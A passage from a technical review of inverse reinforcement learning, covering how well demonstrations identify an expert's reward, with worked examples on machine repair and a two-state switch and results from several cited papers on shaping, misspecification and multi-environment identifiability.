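| Always the first action | +0.005 | −0.69 |
| Always the second action | −0.005 | −0.70 |

The plain score barely separates the learners, but the regularised score clearly distinguishes the two that never vary their action, including the one that earns more than the expert.

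On the worn machine with λ = 1, a learner that always repairs and then always runs scores about 1.23 higher than the expert in plain score but about 1.09 lower in regularised score. Tied actions don't let a different policy match the expert's regularised score, because the expert takes them equally often and any other split lowers that score. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves, for a finite horizon, that a policy reaches the best regularised score exactly when it produces the same distribution of trajectories as the expert.

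A small but non-zero gap still leaves room for differences in particular states. *Beyond Exact Gradients* (2021) converts the identity into a limit on the action probabilities using Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the distance between two distributions by their KL divergence. With natural logarithms, the absolute differences between the learner's and the expert's action probabilities in state s add up to at most √(2ε/(λd(s))), where ε is now the regularised gap. (The paper's constant, 1/(2 ln 2), belongs to logarithms in base 2.)

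With ε = 0.01, λ = 1 and one expected visit, the sum is at most 0.14, so no single probability is off by more than 0.07. That limit rises to 0.22 with λ = 0.1, and to 0.71 with λ = 1 but only 0.01 expected visits. The test is therefore weak when the expert is almost deterministic or when the learner rarely enters the state.

### A test procedure

These results suggest the following test for someone who has a learner, a simulator and some demonstrations that played no part in training.

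1. Look at states that recur in the recordings. If the expert always acts the same way in them, use the action-gap bound. If not, check whether something missing from the state explains the variation, and treat the expert as random only if nothing does.
2. Choose a reward that explains the expert. For a deterministic expert, compute the optimal policy under each candidate, discard the candidates that contradict the recorded actions, and keep the one with the largest action gap. For a random expert, the recorded action frequencies must fit the entropy-regularised policy for that reward and λ.
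3. Run the learner in the environment and compute its score under that reward, with the entropy bonus if the expert is random. Add the sampling error to the measured gap to get ε.
4. Compute ε/Δ, or √(2ε/(λd(s))) for the states that matter.
5. Compare the learner's actions with the expert's in the held-out recordings.
6. If the expert is available, ask what it would do in states that the learner reaches by itself.

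The last two steps don't depend on any reward, so they can reveal an error in the second step. They also cover different states from each other. The held-out recordings show whether the learner would predict the expert correctly, while the questions show what it does after leaving the expert's path.

For a deterministic expert, step 5 consists of counting disagreements. If the learner matches the expert on all 300 held-out decisions, each from a different episode, its error rate on that kind of decision is below 1% with 95% confidence. A user should count disagreements both with and without discounting, because with γ = 0.8 a disagreement at time step 20 adds only about 0.01 to the discounted total.

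For a random expert, the agreement rate is misleading. In the example with payoffs of 1 and 0.99, an exact copy of the expert agrees with it 50% of the time, and a learner that always takes the first action agrees 50.25% of the time. A better measure is the average log-probability that the learner gives to the expert's recorded actions. It is about −0.69 for the exact copy and minus infinity for the other learner, which gives the second action zero probability.

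This measure is closely related to the identity. If a learner follows the entropy-regularised policy for some learned reward, the same derivation with the roles exchanged shows that the expert falls short under that reward by λ times the discounted sum of KL divergences from the expert to the learner, along the expert's path. The average log-probability differs from this divergence only by the expert's entropy, which is the same for every learner. A user can therefore rank learners by average log-probability without knowing the true reward, provided that all steps count equally or both quantities use the same discounting.

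### When any correct answer will do

A learner can fail the test and still do its task well. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, study tasks in which the learner doesn't need to match the expert's choices and sometimes can't. A mathematics question may have millions of correct solutions that differ in method, wording or punctuation, and the learner needs to produce only one. Joshi and colleagues argue that training a language model on expert-written answers is usually a task of this kind.

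In this setting, the learner sees m questions, each with one answer from the expert, but never sees a reward. The true reward belongs to a known finite class R, and in the simplest case it is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expert may choose among correct answers in any way. If every answer to every question is correct and there are infinitely many questions, a learner can score perfectly without training, but no amount of data will reveal which answers the expert prefers on new questions.

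The usual way to copy an expert is maximum likelihood, which picks the policy that makes the recorded answers most probable. Joshi and colleagues show that it can fail even with two candidate rewards. Suppose one reward accepts only the answer 0, and the other accepts both 0 and 1. The first is the true reward, so every recorded answer is 0, and both rewards fit the data. If the policy class contains every way of choosing among answers that some candidate accepts, maximum likelihood determines the learner's answers only on recorded questions, and the learner may answer 1 on all the others. For any number of demonstrations, the questions can be spread so widely that nearly all test questions are new and such a learner's accuracy is close to 0.

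A smaller policy class doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the learner considers only one policy per reward, which picks uniformly among the answers that reward accepts. Of the 20 possible answers to a question, the true reward accepts 11 and a false reward accepts 10. The expert always gives the one answer that both accept. The false reward's policy gives that answer with probability 1/10, and the true reward's policy with probability 1/11. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the false reward, and the learner is right 10% of the time, however many demonstrations it sees.

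The alternative that Joshi and colleagues propose gives every candidate reward a weight of 1 and then processes the demonstrations in order:

1. Answer the question with the answer whose accepting rewards have the largest total weight.
2. Read the expert's answer, and drop every reward that rejects it.
3. Double the weight of every reward that accepts the expert's answer but rejects the learner's.

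The total weight never rises, because the rewards that accept the learner's answer together weigh at least as much as those that accept the expert's. The true reward's weight doubles whenever the learner is wrong. After M mistakes, that weight is 2^M, which cannot exceed the initial total of |R|, so the learner makes at most log₂|R| mistakes. With 1,000 candidate rewards, it makes at most 9, even though it never finds out which of its answers were wrong. In the example with 20 answers, the shared answer has the most weight from the start, and the learner gives it every time.

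To answer new questions, the learner picks one of the m intermediate policies at random. If all the demonstrated answers are optimal, its expected reward falls short of the best possible by at most

[16 ln|R| + 12 ln(2/δ)]/m

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 candidates, a shortfall of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 1,550 demonstrations are enough, regardless of how many answers are possible. A version for imperfect experts uses gentler updates and compares the learner with the expert instead of the optimum. With no limit on how poor the expert is, its bound requires about 190,000 demonstrations for the same accuracy.

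The result is theoretical. The algorithm stores a weight for every candidate reward, so its memory use grows exponentially with the number of parameters in a reward model. The sample bound grows linearly with that number, but for a model with a million 32-bit parameters and a shortfall of 0.1, the bound is still about 3.5 billion demonstrations. Joshi and colleagues leave finding a practical version as an open problem.

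### The case for copying the expert

All of this assumes that the true reward is in the class. Suppose every candidate reward checks only the final number in a solution, while readers also need a valid derivation. A learner that writes only the number gets full marks under every candidate but leaves out the derivation readers need. A learner that copies the expert's solutions closely will include the derivation, even though no candidate reward checks for it.

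Syed and Schapire give a guarantee for this approach that requires only that the reward be bounded. Suppose episodes last H steps, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a deterministic learner differs from the expert's action with probability at most κ at each step of the expert's path. The learner then scores at most 2√κ H² below the expert. The gap is also at most 4κH³ plus the amount by which the expert falls short of the optimum.

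Copying is easier to justify when the expert is good. With H = 10 and κ = 0.0001, the first limit is 2 and the second is 0.4 for an optimal expert, out of a possible 10. For a near-optimal expert, halving the error rate halves the second limit, but the error rate must fall to a quarter of its value to halve the first.

Copying the expert can also need less data. Joshi and colleagues prove that if the expert is optimal and its policy belongs to a known list of 1,000, maximum likelihood needs only about 640 demonstrations for a shortfall of 0.1 with 95% confidence. This guarantee holds under every reward for which the expert is optimal. Their argument against copying applies when the expert chooses among good answers in ways too varied for any such list to cover.

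*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* recommends inferring a reward if a short list of features captures the reward but the policy is hard to describe, and cloning the expert if the reverse is true. When the true reward is in the class of rewards being considered, the paper bounds the score gap directly, without requiring the learned policy's trajectories to resemble the expert's. The bound is twice the largest error in the expert's estimated score under any reward in the class, plus λ times the largest possible difference in total entropy.

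For ten steps with two actions each and λ = 0.01, the entropy term is at most 0.07. A user who needs only the score can therefore make λ small. Inferring similar actions from a similar regularised score requires a λ large enough for differences in behaviour to affect the score noticeably, but the user can't just raise λ, because the identity requires the value that describes the expert.

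## Finding every reward that explains the expert

The tests above need only one reward that explains the expert, but an analyst who wants to know what the expert values has to consider the whole feasible reward set, which contains every reward under which the expert's policy is optimal. As in the opening section, we assume that the analyst knows the expert's policy and the transition probabilities exactly.

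### The inequalities for a perfect optimiser

Take an expert who always chooses the action π(s) in state s and who is optimal in the ordinary sense. A policy is optimal exactly when no single change of action raises its total reward. A reward r is therefore feasible exactly when, for every state s and action a,

r(s, π(s)) + γE[V(s′) | s, π(s)] ≥ r(s, a) + γE[V(s′) | s, a],

where s′ is the next state and V is the value of the expert's policy under r. Since the policy is known, V is a weighted sum of rewards with known weights, so the inequalities are linear in r.

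Ng and Russell characterised the feasible set in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They worked with rewards that depend only on the state, so the immediate reward is the same for every action and cancels. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the remaining comparison of next states from Bellman optimality. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

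(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

R lists the reward of each state. Each row of P_a gives the next-state probabilities from one state under action a, and P_π gives them for the expert's actions. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the value of each state.

In the machine example, the operator repairs a worn machine and runs a sound one, with γ = 0.8. If the worn and sound states have rewards R_w and R_s, the sound state is worth 5R_s and the worn state is worth R_w + 4R_s. In the worn state, repairing leads to the sound state and running leaves the machine worn, so the inequality is 5R_s ≥ R_w + 4R_s, which simplifies to R_s ≥ R_w. In the sound state, both actions lead to the same state, so the inequality is 0 ≥ 0. The operator's behaviour therefore shows only that a sound machine is at least as good as a worn one.

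The machine's actual reward also depends on the action. Let repairs pay 0, running a worn machine x and running a sound one y. The sound state is worth 5y and the worn state 4y. Repairing the worn machine is optimal if 4y ≥ x + 0.8 × 4y, and running the sound one is optimal if 5y ≥ 0.8 × 5y. The feasible set is therefore

x ≤ 0.8y and y ≥ 0.

On a graph of x against y, this is a wedge with its tip at the origin. The true reward, x = 1 and y = 2, lies inside it.

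Even an analyst who knows that y = 2 learns from the original demonstrations only that x is at most 1.6. In the earlier example of unreliable repairs, an expert with x between 0 and 1.6 would keep repairing only if the success rate exceeded x/(8 − 4x). This threshold is zero for x = 0, 25% for the true x = 1, 75% for x = 1.5 and 100% for x = 1.6. The demonstrations therefore don't help predict whether the expert would keep repairing at a given success rate.

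Recordings that miss a state leave more rewards possible, but they still limit the reward in that state. If an operator always runs the worn machine and so never has a sound one, y still cannot exceed 1.25x, because a higher y would have made the repair worthwhile. More generally, Skalse and colleagues write that rewards in unvisited states can vary widely, as long as they do not make those states worth visiting.

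### Three sources of ambiguity

Amin and Singh ask which parts of this ambiguity further observation could remove. It can't rule out a constant reward, such as the zero reward among the game's solutions, because a constant reward fits every expert in every environment. It also can't distinguish a reward from a rescaled version, because multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding the same number to every entry leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. For example, the state rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) describe the same incentives in different units. Amin and Singh call these two cases representational unidentifiability.

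Amin and Singh handle rescaling by shifting and stretching each non-constant reward until its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. For rewards that depend only on the state, they prove that two rewards have the same optimal policies in every possible environment exactly when these standard versions agree. They require a method to identify only non-constant rewards, because an agent with a constant reward may act in any way, including just as an agent with some other reward would. A method guaranteed to recognise the constant reward would therefore get the other agent's reward wrong.

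The third source is that rewards with different standard versions may share an optimal policy in the environment where the analyst watched the expert. Amin and Singh call this experimental unidentifiability. For example, with y = 2, the rewards x = 1 and x = 1.5 both lie in the machine's wedge, but no change of units turns one into the other. Watching the same operator when repairs are less reliable could distinguish them. The next section covers such experiments.

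### Potential shaping

Some changes to a reward are much less obvious than a change of units and still leave the optimal policies alone. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied the practice of adding extra rewards to help a learner along. Potential shaping picks any number Φ(s) for each state and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every move from s to s′. Along a trajectory, the discounted additions are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). Every policy's score therefore changes by the same amount, which depends only on where the agent starts.

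For the machine, let Φ be 0 when it is worn and 5 when it is sound. Repairing a worn machine now gives 0 + 0.8 × 5 = 4 instead of 0, running a sound one gives 2 + 0.8 × 5 − 5 = 1 instead of 2, and repairing a sound one gives −1. Running a worn machine still gives 1. An operator who repairs the worn machine and then keeps running it earns 4 immediately and 1 each day after, for the same score of 8 as before. One who never repairs still scores 5. Shaping rewards the operator in advance for the benefit of the repair, then deducts the same discounted amount from later rewards.

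A flat bonus of 3 for every repair would change the best policy, because the operator would repair a sound machine every day for 3 instead of running it for 2. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs in reward design to bonuses that do not come from a potential. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse. Without further assumptions about the decision problem, any change to the reward other than a potential-based bonus or a positive linear change may lead to suboptimal policies.

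In one fixed environment the analyst does know more. The feasible set of a perfectly optimal expert then has a simple description that includes shaping and goes beyond it:

r(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′) | s, a] − L(s, a).

Here V can be any function of the state, and L(s, a) is the loss from taking action a once instead of the expert's action. L is 0 for the expert's actions and can be any non-negative number for the others. Every such choice of V and L gives a feasible reward, and every feasible reward can be built this way from its own values and losses.

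The true machine reward has V = 8 in the worn state and V = 10 in the sound state. Its losses are 0.6 for running the worn machine and 2 for repairing the sound one. Shaping changes V but neither loss, and rescaling multiplies both losses by the same number. The reward with x = 0 and y = 2 is also feasible, but its losses are 1.6 and 2, so no combination of shaping and rescaling can turn the true reward into this one.

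The count of free numbers shows how little a perfect optimiser reveals. The machine's reward has four entries, and the feasible set still has four free numbers, two values and two losses. The policy restricts only the signs of the losses. As Cao and colleagues note, an analyst can even pay the expert simply for being the expert. A reward of 1 for whatever the expert does and 0 for anything else always explains the behaviour. (The payment should be the same in every state, since otherwise the expert might do better by giving up a small payment to reach a state with a large one.)

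### When the expert's choices are random

An entropy-regularised expert reveals the losses as well as their signs, because it takes a costly action less often than a cheap one. What remains open is V. Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues makes this exact. Fix the transition probabilities, γ, λ and a policy π that gives every action some probability. Then for every function v of the state there is exactly one reward for which π is the entropy-regularised policy and v is its value:

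r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′) | s, a].

One half of the proof follows from rearranging two equations. The expert's policy satisfies λ log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), and Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]. Solving for r gives the formula with v = V, so no other reward can produce both this policy and this value function.

The other half has to show that the formula works for any v, including one chosen at random. Define r by the formula and let V be the best regularised value under that r. Because the action probabilities add up to 1, V(s) = λ log Σ exp[Q(s, a)/λ]. Now write g(s) = [V(s) − v(s)]/λ and substitute the formula for r. The result is

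exp g(s) = Σ π(a|s) exp(γE[g(s′) | s, a]).

At the state where g takes its smallest value, m, every term on the right is an average of numbers that are at least exp(γm), so m ≥ γm. Since γ is below 1, m cannot be negative. By the same argument, the largest value of g cannot be positive. So g is 0 everywhere, V equals v, and the policy that belongs to r is π.

Cao and colleagues confirm the result by counting. With n states and k actions, a reward has nk entries. The policy gives n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. So n numbers remain free, one for each state. For the machine, two of the four numbers are free, whereas all four were free when the expert was a perfect optimiser.

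### Two rewards for one policy

A simple example has two states, A and B, and two actions. "Stay" keeps the agent where it is, and "switch" moves it to the other state. Let γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, and suppose the expert always chooses each action with probability 0.5, so log π = log 0.5 = −0.693. The table gives the rewards for two choices of v.

| Value of A and B | Stay in A | Switch from A | Stay in B | Switch from B |
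|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| 2 and 0 | 0.307 | 1.307 | −0.693 | −1.693 |

With the first reward, all actions are equally good for the agent. With the second, being in A is worth 2 more than being in B. Leaving A gives a reward 1 higher than staying, but the agent loses a future advantage of 0.5 × 2 = 1. Entering A from B gives a reward 1 lower than staying, but the agent gains the same future advantage. These effects cancel in both states, so the agent stays or moves with equal probability. An ordinary optimiser would also be indifferent between all policies under either reward, even though the second is not constant.

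The two rewards lead to different behavior if the switch breaks and both actions leave the agent where it is. An agent with the first reward still chooses each action half the time. An agent with the second reward presses the broken switch 73% of the time in A and 27% of the time in B, because the actions now differ only in their immediate rewards. An analyst could not predict which of these behaviors would occur from records of the working switch, however long.

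We can always choose v = 0, which gives r = λ log π. Under this reward, the expert has no reason to look ahead. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy IRL methods tacitly assume this when they set action probabilities proportional to exp(r). For the operator with λ = 1, who repairs a worn machine 56% of the time, the reward is about −0.58 for repairing and −0.82 for running. Repairing therefore has the higher reward, although the true reward is 1 for running and 0 for repairing.

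The same choice connects IRL with plain copying. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that, even with finite data, fitting a policy by maximum likelihood is equivalent to solving the regularised game over rewards of the form λ log p(a|s), where p is a candidate policy. The recovered reward is therefore the cloned policy in another notation. The paper also extends the results about which rewards a policy determines, from finite state and action spaces to general ones. Cao and colleagues' result applies to the economists' model with private shocks too, because that model, as Kang shows, yields the same choice probabilities.

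The remaining ambiguity does not affect comparisons between policies in the original environment. Two rewards that explain the same regularised expert differ by v(s) − γE[v(s′)] for some function v, which is potential shaping averaged over the next state. The difference in score between any two policies in that environment is therefore the same under both rewards. An analyst who knows λ can say exactly how much better one policy is than another there without knowing the reward.

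The logarithm makes the estimated rewards for rare actions sensitive to small changes in how often they are recorded. If the operator lapses once in 500 recorded decisions instead of twice, the estimated reward for the lapse falls by 0.69λ. If the recording contains no lapses, the formula gives minus infinity.

### Comparing what the data leave open with what a use requires

The test by Skalse and colleagues from the opening section is whether any two rewards that produce the same data also give the same answer for the intended use. If the data can be computed from an intermediate object, such as the Q function, any ambiguity in that object carries over to the data.

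To apply the test, Skalse and colleagues list the changes to a reward that leave the data, or the answer, unchanged. Because their rewards may depend on the next state, the list includes redistribution, which moves reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the expected reward the same. They also assume that an optimal expert takes each optimal action some of the time. An action the expert never takes must then be strictly worse than the ones it takes, which rules out the zero reward unless the expert uses every action.

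The table gives their results for unlimited data from one environment. "Maximum causal entropy" is another name for the entropy-regularised policy. A Boltzmann-rational expert applies the same exponential to ordinary optimal values. The last two columns cover uses in that environment.

| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal | Enough to find an optimal policy? | Enough to rank all policies? |
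|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal expert | Any change that keeps the same optimal actions | Yes | No |
| Boltzmann-rational expert | Shaping and redistribution | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum-causal-entropy expert | Shaping and redistribution | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Changes to impossible moves | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal Φ in all start states, and changes to unreachable moves | Yes | Yes |
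| Error-free comparisons of fragments | At least rescaling and changes to impossible moves; in some environments, any change that preserves the order of single-step rewards and keeps zero at zero | Not always | Not always |
| Error-free comparisons of whole trajectories | At least rescaling, the same restricted shaping, and changes to unreachable moves | Not always | Not always |
| Choices between lotteries over whole trajectories | Rescaling, the same restricted shaping, and changes to unreachable moves | Yes | Yes |

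The ranking column relies on a theorem from *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022). Two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when shaping, redistribution and positive rescaling turn one into the other. Observing a perfect optimiser is not enough to determine this order. For example, under the true machine reward, an operator who never repairs scores 5 and one who always repairs scores 0. With x = −1 and y = 2, which explains the expert equally well, they score −5 and 0, so their order reverses. The ranking matters when a learning algorithm may stop at a suboptimal policy.

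Surprisingly, noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones. In the noisy model, a person prefers the better trajectory with a probability that rises with the difference in return. With a noise parameter of 1, the person picks the better one 73% of the time if the difference is 1, and 88% of the time if it is 2. The error rate thus shows how large the difference is, while a person who never errs reveals only which trajectory is better. Suppose three outcomes of a one-step episode are worth 0, 1 and h, with h above 1. Their order is the same for every h, so it can't show whether an even gamble between the first and the last has a higher expected reward than the middle one, which is true only if h is above 2.

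This advantage depends on people making errors in exactly the assumed way, and on repeating each comparison often enough to measure the error rate. Much of the information from comparing fragments also depends on an unusual option to compare a single step with an empty fragment, which in effect reveals the reward for that step.

Ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can be serious in another. Suppose a repair succeeds half the time, and one reward gives 1 for a success and −1 for a failure while a second gives 100 and −100. Both average 0, so watching the expert can't distinguish them. If the success rate rises to 60%, the averages become 0.2 and 20. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities change, you can pick any expected value and find a reward that fits the old data and has that value under the new probabilities. This result requires rewards that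 depend on the next state. If rewards depend only on state and action, they can't be redistributed among next states, but v can still be chosen freely.

Two data sources together narrow down the reward more than either does alone if each can distinguish some pair of rewards that the other cannot. But Skalse and colleagues find that most sources leave similar ambiguities about the reward in a fixed environment, so they see more promise in data from several environments.

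### Assuming the wrong kind of expert

All of these results assume that the analyst's model of the expert is correct. Skalse and Abate study what happens when it is wrong and the method returns a reward that would produce the observed policy under that wrong model. They determine when every such reward still has the same optimal policies as the true reward, or still ranks all policies as the true reward does.

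The optimality model allows for no errors, because it treats every action the expert ever takes as optimal. Suppose the machine operator very occasionally makes mistakes, sometimes running a worn machine and sometimes repairing a sound one. Running the worn machine then requires x = 0.8y, and repairing the sound one requires y = 0. Only the zero reward satisfies both, even if the operator makes a mistake only once in a thousand days. Practical methods avoid this by allowing some violations of the inequalities, which amounts to using a different model.

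The Boltzmann-rational model can be wrong in more ways and still lead to the right optimal policies. It does so as long as the expert takes every action with nonzero probability and its most frequent actions are exactly the optimal ones. An operator who picks the best action 60% of the time, regardless of the stakes, meets these conditions. The analyst would infer a loss of log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 for a mistake in either state, instead of the true 0.6 and 2, but would still conclude that a worn machine needs repair. The analyst can also rank all policies correctly if the model has the wrong noise level, but not if it is wrong in any other way.

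An entropy-regularised expert can fail even the weaker condition, because it values having many options later. Suppose one door gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while another gives no reward and leads to a room with ten actions that also give none. With λ = 1 and no discounting, the ten actions add an entropy bonus of log 10 ≈ 2.3, so the expert takes the second door 79% of the time. An analyst who assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert concludes that the second door is better by 1.3, when it is actually worse by 1.

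Assuming the wrong value of λ does not change how the inferred reward ranks policies. If the analyst assumes 2λ, the log-probability term in Cao and colleagues' formula doubles. Doubling v as well gives exactly twice the reward found with the right λ. Because v can be any function, the feasible set as a whole changes only in scale. The scale matters if the analyst later combines the inferred reward with a cost in money.

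### A slightly wrong discount factor

Skalse and Abate also proved in 2022 that a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities can change the optimal policies of the inferred reward. They presumed that a nearly correct value would give a nearly correct reward, but left the question open. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they found that this is not guaranteed.

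Their measure of how far apart two rewards are first applies shaping and redistribution to make each reward as small as possible, then scales each to length 1 and takes half the distance between the results. It is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in exactly opposite orders. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. The plain difference between the entries would not work, because doubling a reward changes every entry without changing how it ranks policies, and two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together even though they rank all policies in opposite orders.

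If the analyst assumes the wrong γ or the wrong transition probabilities, the inferred reward may be at least 0.5 from the true one, however small the error. This holds for all three standard models of the expert, in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

For example, let the expert's next state be A 73% of the time, whether it starts in state A or state B, with γ = 0.5 and λ = 1. Suppose the true reward is one that explains this by giving 1 more for ending up in A than in B. The analyst assumes γ = 0.51 and happens to choose v = 200 for A and 0 for B. The resulting reward fits the observed policy perfectly under the assumed γ, but the shaping terms no longer cancel under the true γ. They leave a penalty of 0.01 × 200 = 2 for every arrival in A, so the inferred reward favours B by 1, which is the exact opposite of the true reward and at a distance of 1 from it.

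This is an extreme worst case, in which the analyst's reward runs from about −102 to 199 to explain a preference of size 1. If the analyst admits only rewards between −3 and 3, the values of A and B can differ by at most 4.7. The error is then below 0.05 and cannot reverse the preference. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but they warn that the restricted set must contain the true reward. The size of the inferred rewards is therefore worth checking in practice. Rewards far larger than the differences they need to explain are a sign that a small error in γ could matter a great deal.

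Another of their theorems shows that two almost identical policies can come from rewards that are almost exact opposites, in any model where the policy varies continuously with the reward. Small errors in the observed policy, such as those from a finite sample, can therefore almost reverse the inferred reward, even when the size of the rewards is limited. If the expert's next state is A 50.1% of the time, the inferred reward favours A, and if it is 49.9%, it favours B. With λ = 1, however, the difference in reward is only 0.004 per step, so acting on the wrong sign loses little reward. The distance measure does not reflect how small this difference is, because it scales every reward to length 1. The loss is larger for an expert whose λ is large in the units the user cares about.

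A wrong discount factor is a realistic problem because, as Skalse and Abate noted, published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. People may not discount by a constant factor at all. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), which joins the two lines of work and adds new results, reviews attempts to build better models of the expert. Evans and colleagues modelled experts who discount hyperbolically, which means more steeply over short delays than long ones. Singh and colleagues allowed for different attitudes to risk. Chan and colleagues tested many models from behavioural psychology and found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. This is more encouraging than the worst-case theorems, although it covers only the cases they tried.

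Demonstrations alone cannot determine both the expert's reward and the model of how the expert makes decisions. A person who maximises a reward behaves exactly like one who minimises its negative. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring simple explanations does not solve this problem. A method that learns the reward and the model together from the demonstrations can still arrive at a degenerate pair. An analyst therefore has to bring in some knowledge of the expert's decision-making from another source.

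## Narrowing down the reward with new environments and assumptions

An analyst who has watched only the working switch cannot tell which of the two rewards for states A and B the expert has. Choosing the wrong one leads to wrong predictions once the switch breaks. Under the first reward, which is constant, the expert still chooses evenly. Under the second, which makes being in A worth 2 more than being in B, the expert presses the broken switch with probability 0.731 in A and 0.269 in B.

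### Reading the reward from a broken switch

If the analyst can also watch the expert use the broken switch, the calculation runs backwards. The record from the working switch implies that r(s, a) = log 0.5 + v(s) − 0.5v(next state). In A, switching therefore pays 0.5[v(A) − v(B)] more than staying. With the broken switch, both actions have the same future, so only this immediate difference affects the choice between them:

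0.5[v(A) − v(B)] = log(0.731/0.269) = 1.

So v(A) − v(B) = 2, which determines the second reward up to a constant. Adding c to both values would add 0.5c to every reward without changing behaviour.

State B provides a check. Its equation is −0.5[v(A) − v(B)] = log(0.269/0.731) = −1, so v(A) − v(B) is again 2. If the expert had pressed the broken switch 73% of the time in both states, state A would have given 2 and state B −2, and no single reward could have explained the expert's behavior in both.

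The two states can give the same estimate even when the model is wrong. Suppose the second record comes from a colleague who has the same reward but chooses more randomly, with λ = 2 instead of 1. The colleague presses the broken switch 62% of the time in A and 38% in B. An analyst who assumes λ = 1 gets v(A) − v(B) = 1 from both states, which is half the true value.

### Two environments or two discount factors

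The same method works for any two experts who share a reward and a value of λ but face different transition probabilities or discount factors. Use the subscripts 1 and 2 for their environments. Each expert's policy gives an expression for the same reward, and setting the two expressions equal gives, for every state and action,

v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] − v₂(s) + γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)] = λ log π₂(a|s) − λ log π₁(a|s).

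The expectations are over the next state after action a in state s. The analyst knows the right-hand side and has to find v₁ and v₂ for each state. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding c/(1 − γ₁) to every v₁ and c/(1 − γ₂) to every v₂ only adds c to the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that if this is the only freedom left, the two policies either determine the reward up to a constant or have no reward in common.

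Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test that a computer can run. The coefficients of the left-hand side form a matrix with one row for each state–action pair and one column for each unknown value. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, meaning that it has that many independent rows. The matrix for the working and broken switches is shown below.

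| | v₁(A) | v₁(B) | v₂(A) | v₂(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Stay in B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Switch from A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Switch from B | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |

Subtracting the first row from the third gives (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0), and subtracting the second from the fourth gives the negative of that. One row is therefore redundant, and the rank is 3 = 2 × 2 − 1, as required. If the second record came from another working switch with the same discount factor, the rank would be only 2, so more records of the same situation don't help.

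Observing experts with different discount factors can also narrow down the reward, even in the same environment. An agent with the second reward and γ = 0.8 switches 35% of the time in A and 65% in B, because it gives more weight to the future advantage of being in A. An agent with the first reward still chooses evenly. In general, two discount factors identify the reward if and only if the state values must all be equal whenever, within each state, every action leads to the same expected next value. The broken switch fails this condition because its actions have the same consequences, so the discount factor cannot affect the choice between them.

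Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random problems with 18 states and five actions, and the rank was always 35, as required. They also recovered the reward on a 100-cell grid from two experts, one whose moves were random 20% of the time and one whose moves were random 40% of the time. The two experts can be the same person before and after a change in conditions, provided the person has adapted and still has the same reward. Rolland and colleagues suggest using this approach in economics and finance, where conditions change constantly.

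### When the second environment is too similar

A pair of environments can pass the rank test and still be almost useless. Suppose the second switch works 98% of the time instead of never. The rank is still 3, but an expert with the second reward now presses the switch in A 50.25% of the time, compared with 50% when the switch always works. If the analyst knows the first policy exactly and uses only decisions made in A, estimating v(A) − v(B) with a standard error of 0.2 takes about 500 decisions with the broken switch but about 3.9 million with the 98% switch.

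Cao and colleagues suggest checking for this with the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it responds to changes in different combinations of the unknowns. The smallest is always zero because of the constant, so the useful measure is the largest divided by the second smallest. The larger this ratio, the more a small error in the observed policy can distort the reward. The ratio is 5.8 for the broken switch and 494 for the 98% switch.

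The rank itself is unreliable if the analyst has only estimated the transition probabilities. Two estimates of the same random environment will differ by chance, and this can make the rank look sufficient when it isn't. Rolland and colleagues prove that the true matrix passes if the second-smallest singular value of the estimated one exceeds

ε√(2|A|) × max(γ₁, γ₂),

where |A| is the number of actions and ε bounds the error in each estimated transition matrix. For the two switches this expression equals ε. The singular value is about 0.29 for the broken switch and 0.0045 for the 98% switch. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/ε², so confirming the second case takes roughly 4,000 times as many.

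### What no expert can reveal, and when it matters

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can identify an unrestricted reward, even up to a constant, when the state includes an exogenous variable. Such a variable changes independently of what the agent does, like the weather or a market price. Suppose an agent loses 1 on every rainy day, regardless of its action or the rest of the state. It cannot make rain less likely, so the loss never affects its choices, and observing those choices cannot reveal it.

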